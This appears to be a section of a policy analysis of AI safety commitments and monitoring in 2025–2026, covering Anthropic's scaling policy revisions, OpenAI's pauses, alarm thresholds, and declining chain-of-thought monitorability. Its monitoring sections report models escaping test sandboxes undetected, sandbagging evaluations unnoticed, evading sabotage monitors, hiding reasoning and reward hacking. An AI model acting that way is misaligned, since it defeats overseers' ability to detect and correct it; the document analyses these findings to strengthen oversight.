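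### Expert trials and evidence from real use

Some evidence comes from trials in which people do real work with a model's help. In early 2025, METR used this method to measure how AI affected the speed of experienced programmers, and found that it slowed them down. Data from a follow-up study suggested that newer models did speed up their work, but by then METR considered the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Others were running agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on each task a less useful measure of their speed. The trial had assumed that programmers would agree to work without AI and do one task at a time, and both assumptions became less realistic as models improved.

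METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design, in which nobody has to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 for eight hours of active work on making the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the difference between two models on one task. To judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, a company would need many more tasks and an idea of how useful Opus 4.6 itself is.

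Trials are slow compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, while a trial of whether AI helps people with biological weapons work took months. The results of such a trial could easily describe a model the company has already replaced. METR's automated tests are faster, but still take at least one to two weeks for each model.

Evaluators can also give models ordinary work and have staff judge the results. In November 2026, Epoch AI did this with six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them lead its general index of AI capabilities. OpenAI has likewise found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Models can still score higher on such tests. The tests are most relevant to whether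 AI can take over research, and much less relevant to cyberattacks, where a model may succeed without the judgement expected of an employee.

A model has less reason to suspect a test when the data comes from real use, but a company gets that data only once people are using the model. It can collect some before public release, during training and internal use, as OpenAI does. For the worst risks, it cannot wait for clear evidence from real use, because the first confirmed case of a model helping to make a bioweapon would be the disaster that the evaluation was meant to prevent.

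Chan expected that once companies could no longer show that a model was incapable of causing harm, they would have to show that the protections around it prevented harm. Researchers can test those protections by having people play the part of a hostile model and look for ways past them. In early 2025, Chan told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests.

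## 2025 to 2026: what companies did when their thresholds came due

AI companies wrote their safety policies for the point at which they could no longer show that a model was incapable of something dangerous. Anthropic reached that point with one threshold in May 2025 and strengthened its protections, as it had promised. In February 2026 it came close to that point with another threshold, did some of the extra work voluntarily, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

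### The third safety level

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons or similar ones. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. Its 2024 rules were designed to fail closed, so that uncertainty was enough to require stronger protections. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related content, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and security controls against theft of the model's weights.

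Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, on 14 May 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The new standard excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is plausible, but because of the timing of the change, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fitted the standard to the risk or to what its security team had managed to build.

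### A threshold that Anthropic could not confidently rule out

The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff to judge that the model had not crossed the threshold.

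Anthropic supplemented that judgement with a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Sabotage here means that a model misuses its access inside an organisation, for example by tampering with its successor's training or with evidence about its own safety. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report and had access to unredacted text.

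This was a good way to handle an ambiguous threshold. Whether one model is clearly more capable than another is much easier to agree on than whether it could replace a colleague. Anthropic could do the work without settling the harder question, which it removed from the policy fourteen days later.

### Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, compared it with the old policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They explain that Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold and the affirmative case. The company kept only the higher of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

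The most disputed change concerned pausing. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those protections in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights is now only one of these recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

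Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model past the AI research threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

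In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances too.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. Without that information, Anthropic would have kept the stronger protections under the old policy but now keeps the weaker ones.

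### What replaced the old triggers

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to reassess its models after a set increase in effective compute or a set number of months. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, instead specifies when the company must publish a report on the risks.

| What happens | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | A risk report on all public models, and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Every three to six months, describing the situation on a date at most 30 days before publication |
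| Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model | An analysis of that model's risks | When it releases the model |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of the determination |

The internal trigger covers only risks from automated research and from models acting against their developers' intentions in sensitive settings.

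These numbers also rest on assumptions about how long a report stays accurate. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance in July so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice, and it wants reports to remain "applicable over several months". If the company publishes every six months and uses the full allowance, its latest report will describe a situation seven months old by the time the next one appears. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated in 2024, effective compute would grow about 8-fold in those seven months. Fourfold growth used to be enough to require a new assessment. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow more than 60-fold.

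The separate analyses of new models shorten this delay, but they may not cover later changes to the permissions or monitoring of a model that Anthropic has already analysed. For example, in the month after a report, the company might give its internal agents wider permissions or relax the monitoring that the report described. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its reports or to disclose noteworthy changes, but it would generally disclose them in the next report, which may be five months away.

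The deadline for internal models also depends on how quickly Anthropic recognises a risk, because the 30 days start when it makes the determination, not when staff start using the model. The policy sets no deadline for the determination. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive drafts of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

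Deciding whether a model is "significantly" more capable or riskier also takes judgement. As a useful safeguard, the policy has Anthropic compare a new model with models whose risks it has already analysed in public, not simply with the previous model. Small improvements made without an analysis will therefore add up until they require one.

The policy does not restrict a model if a risk report is late, so this rule fails open, like the deadlines in Anthropic's 2023 policy. An outside reviewer checks compliance about once a year and could find a missed deadline only after the fact.

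METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report, though on time, did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research. Under the 2024 rules, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not make the case for safety. Now its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. An outside reviewer's disagreement becomes public but does not bind them.

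Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later. The result comes from a comparison with jailbreaks that outsiders found between April and September. Outsiders will presumably get better at finding them, so the comparison needs repeating even though the goal is complete.

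### Anthropic meets its AI research threshold

The remaining AI research threshold came due within nine months. Anthropic considers the threshold met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the rate likely without much help from AI, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so in Anthropic's example, where a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

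In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who did not take part in the study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

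Outsiders cannot settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The review also came late, on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, four days later.

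On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Including expected progress was an improvement because it addressed Stein-Perlman's 2024 objection that a company that waits to observe a year of dramatic acceleration will find out too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Zinner notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

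Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of critical development work, with AI searching the logs for threats. Anthropic also promises outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It is unclear whether this promise applies to any current model, because the determination rests partly on models that do not exist yet. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications.

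### OpenAI's pauses and reviews

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI had made. The company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

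The September pause followed an incident rather than a date or a capability threshold. It shows that a leading developer can stop its most important work for 11 days, but a company that relies on incidents to decide when to stop will do so only after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it now requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before release. In effect, an approval expires when the company wants to move the model to the next stage. This rule fails closed, because the model stays at its current stage until the review is complete. It also follows risk more closely than a calendar deadline, since a model used by thousands of employees has more opportunities to cause harm than one in a research environment. Reviews between stages would not by themselves catch changes within a stage, such as a new tool for a model that staff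 already use.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November, he outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while still opposing a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. This limit would require developers to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

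Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). He described the 14-day wait as an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

A minimum wait works better than a maximum interval between tests when progress accelerates. Models then improve more in the six months between two reports, so a fixed reporting interval offers less protection, while a fixed wait becomes a larger part of each development cycle. A 14-day wait adds about 12% to a 120-day cycle but doubles a 14-day one. If developing each model requires using the previous one, a 60-day wait limits a company to about six generations a year, however good its models become at research. A 14-day wait would barely limit the company, since it would allow up to 26.

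Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations would follow once self-improvement took off, which he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

Anthropic's wait can also end before its risk analysis is due. Suppose the company finishes training a model and determines on the same day that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic may use the model to work on a successor after 14 days, but need not publish its analysis of the risks until day 30. As Anthropic words the commitment, the wait ends after 14 days whether or not the company has finished its tests.

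Anthropic instead postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

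### Did the old commitment bind Anthropic?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected Anthropic's move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and conceded that the old policy had easily given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". But he argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

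Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic extended the exception to cases where any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. By then, many people had taken the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

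Part of Anthropic's defence is that the thresholds proved ambiguous, and the record supports this. The company reworded its AI research threshold in April and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had to decide, for example, whether the threshold was met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, leaving overall progress steady, and it decided that it was not. Ambiguity is a fair reason to change how a company measures danger, but it doesn't explain why the company should also change its response to the danger it finds.

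Anthropic argues that the consequences of crossing a threshold distorted judgments about whether a model had crossed it. If crossing requires very expensive protections or a pause, a company has a reason not to declare it. Later events fit this argument. Once the AI research threshold no longer required a pause, Anthropic declared it met on the basis of a forecast, before it thought any of its models had crossed it. Faster progress could also explain the declaration, and one case is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The change also gives outsiders less protection, because declaring the threshold met now commits the company to less.

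Anthropic's main argument is that one developer's pause would not make the world safer, because developers with weaker protections would continue and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing comparable risk reports. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

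Events in the autumn weakened the argument against acting alone. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's prospectus as meaning that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed its next training run. Falling behind is a much stronger concern for a year-long pause than for a six-week one, and a promise of short, conditional delays might have survived the February rewrite.

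Critics make the more basic objection that a commitment binds no one if the company can rewrite it when it comes due, because the company will pause only if its leaders still want to. Anthropic's ASL-3 promise did have some force, since the company introduced expensive protections when its policy required them, although it first narrowed the security standard. The critics' objection is stronger for the promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew before having to keep it.

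The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, brought the criticism to a wider public on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, by organising a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). They range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

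Much of the dispute is about who may change a limit. An airline cannot extend an aircraft's limit of validity on its own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission. Amodei's proposed legislation would put some limits beyond the company's control, but until it passes, Anthropic can shorten or lengthen its 14-day wait on its own.

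## 2025 to 2026: monitors whose alarm settings and signals went out of date

Delaying a model does not show what it will do once people are using it, so companies also rely on monitors. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring outside customers' copies of the model for misbehaviour whenever those copies used tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this came at "significant compute cost". Monitors also have lifetime assumptions, because people set their alarms for a certain amount and mix of traffic and rely on a signal, such as the model's written reasoning, to keep revealing what the model is doing.

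### How companies choose an alarm setting

A typical monitor gives each conversation a score for how suspicious it looks. The company picks a cut-off and sends every conversation above it to human reviewers. A lower cut-off catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones. (Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are something else, since they apply to a model's test results and not to single conversations.)

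Suppose a service handles one million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 1,000 false alerts a day, and a team that can review 1,500 has time to spare. If use grows to twenty million conversations a day, the same setting produces 20,000 false alerts. To bring that down to 1,500, the company must cut the false-alarm rate to 0.0075%, or about one in 13,300 harmless conversations.

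The stricter cut-off misses more harmful conversations, and how many more depends on how well the scores separate them from harmless ones. Suppose the scores for each group form a bell curve, the two curves are equally wide with centres four standard deviations apart, and one conversation in a million is harmful. The original cut-off then catches 82% of harmful conversations, and the stricter one catches 58%.

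| Conversations a day | False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | What reviewers read | Harmful conversations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | Everything | 0.8 of 1 |
| 20 million | 0.1% | 20,000 | 1,500 at random | about 1 of 20 |
| 20 million | 0.0075% | 1,500 | Nearly everything | about 12 of 20 |

Leaving alerts unread is much worse than raising the cut-off if reviewers take alerts at random or in order of arrival. If they start with the highest scores, the result is the same, because they read the same conversations as they would under the stricter cut-off. Either way, the measure fails open, since the conversations nobody reads continue.

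The company could have worked out the limit in advance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 1,500 reviews cover 1.5 million conversations. If traffic doubles each year, it grows from 1 million to 1.5 million in about seven months, and after that the company needs more reviewers or a new cut-off.

Monitoring twenty million conversations at the old alarm setting would require more than 13 times as many reviewers. A cheaper option is to have a second AI model read the alerts first. That model will also dismiss some real cases, so the company has to measure how many the monitor and the second model miss together.

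OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitoring by multiplying the share of bad cases flagged by the share of harmless cases left alone. The score is useful for comparing how easy different models are to monitor, but it's a poor guide to whether a review team can handle the alerts. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of bad cases, one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the other with 0.0075%. Their scores are nearly the same, at 0.7992 and 0.7999, but at twenty million conversations a day the first produces 18,500 more false alerts.

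Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because they never reach a reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to find models cheating on its evaluations and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated the monitor's misses by running it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's count of cheating cases as a lower bound. The estimate of misses applies to the next model only if that model cheats in ways that resemble those examples.

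### When the traffic or the model changes

An alarm setting can go out of date even if traffic does not grow. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary conversations and 2% of those about computer security, where innocent questions often look suspicious. If security makes up 2.5% of conversations, the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.1%. If its share rises to 10%, perhaps because the company has released a better coding agent, the overall rate rises to about 0.25%. The monitor then raises about two and a half times as many false alarms, although its accuracy on each topic has not changed.

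Changes in language can instead make a safety classifier miss harmful requests. The classifier learns from examples of how people phrased such requests at one time. If people adopt new slang or start asking about a substance absent from the examples, it may score a harmful request too low. Reviewers soon notice a flood of false alerts, but they may mistake a drop in alerts for a drop in harmful requests. The company needs freshly labelled examples to check whether the classifier is missing more of them.

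AISI has measured what happens when the monitored model changes. In tests it reported on 2 December 2026, researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in the sandbox with the weakest defences, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier.

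Someone who relied on tests of this kind of monitor with the earlier models would have underestimated the rate of undetected escapes by a factor of at least three. But the 45% depends on the model's ability both to leave the sandbox and to do so unnoticed, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the monitor detecting less. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and even that version refused to try in 64% of runs. With those refusals included, about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

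The trend is not perfectly steady either. The latest model AISI tested, code-named Derwent, scored 32%, below Mythos 5.2 but well above the earlier models. AISI did not say who developed it. These tests measure the effect of a new model, not how quickly a classifier goes out of date as language or topics change.

### Why reasoning is readable

In the sandbox tests, the monitor had access only to actions. Many monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. This text can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

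In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by 41 researchers from AI companies, AISI, universities and non-profits, described monitoring models' written reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity. It gave two reasons why the reasoning may be informative. The first is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token. A chain of steps too long for those layers has to continue through the text already written, which serves as working memory. People can usually understand that text because models learned language from human writing.

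The other reason is habit. Models often write out steps that they could have done without writing. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in those steps, but when models write only from habit, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety, because the model may not have needed to write down the harmful part of its reasoning.

Both reasons depend on how developers train models. They usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. Korbak and colleagues listed four developments that could change this:

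- Much more reinforcement learning on final answers could make the reasoning drift away from readable English, because this training does not reward readability.
- Developers could start grading the reasoning, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. The text might then reflect the model's actual decisions less faithfully.
- Training on final answers could affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both.
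- New architectures could let models do long reasoning internally, without writing any of it.

Using the monitor can also make its signal less informative. If developers use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks over many runs, they may gradually favour models whose reasoning reveals less. The lifetime assumption here is that developers won't use the monitor this way too much, though nobody knows how much is too much.

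Korbak and colleagues asked companies to measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing it. If a model's reasoning became less readable during training, for instance, a company might go back to an earlier version. The researchers also thought a developer could reasonably accept a slightly less effective monitor if grading the reasoning made the model much safer.

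### Reassuring results, then a sharp fall

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported the first large set of measurements, and the results were encouraging. It describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some evaluations, researchers changed a detail of the task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. Others tested whether the monitor could identify the steps a model had used to solve a problem, or judge whether the model had cheated.

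In almost every setting, reading a model's reasoning worked much better than looking only at its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI tracked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, but warned that these could not rule out a loss at a much larger scale.

OpenAI's follow-up study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, tested whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. Researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with harmless instructions about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often noticed that they were failing but still could not comply. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

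OpenAI did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It called the test a canary, meaning an early warning, and promised to report the result for its future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. This was good practice because OpenAI stated an assumption that had been implicit and committed to checking it regularly.

The warning came with GPT-6 Astra, which had a control score of 60.9%, according to Forkast. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 16.1%, close to the highest score in the earlier study. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on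 sabotage tasks.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit is also changing, because Astra has to write down its reasoning for considerably fewer tasks than earlier models did. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, and Astra could solve problems that would take about 40. The times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of harmful tasks.

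AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Its report gives no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In November, OpenAI published research on the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). It found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without writing. Forkast reports that Astra uses one such change, recurrent depth, which makes its internal steps harder to read. If that report is correct, the last danger on the July 2025 list became real in little more than a year.

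Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The earlier study had found that reinforcement learning reduced that control in its small open model. Both results may be correct for the models and methods tested, but a developer who treated the earlier one as a general rule would have been wrong within months. Control and unwritten reasoning are imperfect measures of how well a monitor will work, but together they led the researchers to expect that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

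### What to do with a weaker signal

OpenAI released Astra despite these results, arguing that the model was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence of improvement only if the monitoring detects as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as it did of Sol's. Otherwise, Astra could be misbehaving as often as Sol, with half as much of it detected. A real improvement is plausible, since Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring.

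The test had worked as an early warning, but OpenAI had not said in advance what score would delay a release. The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the code has companies file reports on monitorability with the AI Office, so a regulator should at least learn of such a fall. She also notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the July 2025 paper and has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Competition makes such a race hard to avoid, since a company that gives up a more capable design to keep reasoning readable may lose customers to one that does not.

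Companies can regain some of their ability to monitor models. OpenAI's 2025 study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to the abilities of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Asking a model follow-up questions about what it did, and reading the reasoning behind its replies, also helped. Both methods still depend on reasoning that people or monitors can understand.

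*Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post from September, argues that monitoring a model's reasoning will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year it will very likely be unable to do its present job. The post also says OpenAI has no promising backup, although the company is investing in other methods. AISI is less pessimistic and still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

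AISI had expected some decline. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. Taylor added a personal view that oversight was "pretty decent" at the time, and that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehaved, but that this might be the easy period. By December, AISI had tracked the relevant properties through its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

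Two days before that report, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from AISI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI believes, though it is highly uncertain, that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

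The warning is that monitors could fall behind the models they watch even while improving. OpenAI found in 2025 that more capable monitors did better, and that giving monitors more time to reason helped most when they could read the monitored model's reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, developers lose part of the benefit of building better monitors.

### How long to keep the logs

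When a monitor misses something, investigators need records of what the model did. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the inputs and outputs of its future ASL-3 models to be kept for at least 30 days, by the customer where applicable, to help in an emergency. The policy set the same minimum for logs of all internal use.

A 30-day minimum for keeping logs is enough only if somebody notices the problem within 30 days. Suppose an agent first gains unauthorised access on 1 March and staff discover it on 15 April, 45 days later. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, those from the first 15 days are gone, including the record of how the agent got in. In cases like those in the California governor's order, where agents went undetected for months, the surviving logs might show only the latest activity.

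Longer retention is riskier because stored conversations contain private information and are worth stealing, and Anthropic said it would explore exceptions for low-risk uses. But old logs become more useful when monitors improve, because a company can search them for whatever its previous monitor missed. If a better monitor takes 60 days to build and test, a company that keeps logs for 30 days will already have deleted those from the time it discovered the need for one.

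## 2025 to 2026: protections that weaken in long conversations and long-running agents

Logs can show investigators when a protection stopped working. Sometimes it stops partway through a single conversation, even though the model, monitor and traffic volume haven't changed. Developers have mostly trained and tested safeguards on short exchanges, implicitly assuming that they would also work in long ones.

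### OpenAI's safeguards in long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive interactions with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that the company published a post about mental health crises after The New York Times covered the lawsuit.

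In that post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules, which a test of only the first reply would miss.

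OpenAI made several changes over the next nine months. In September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decides whether to switch models message by message, and that any switch is temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In October, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail them.

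A message that looks harmless by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to take such signs into account. A separate model writes short factual notes about them, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time for use in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It also omits the length of the conversations, so readers cannot tell how far into a conversation the improved safeguards still work.

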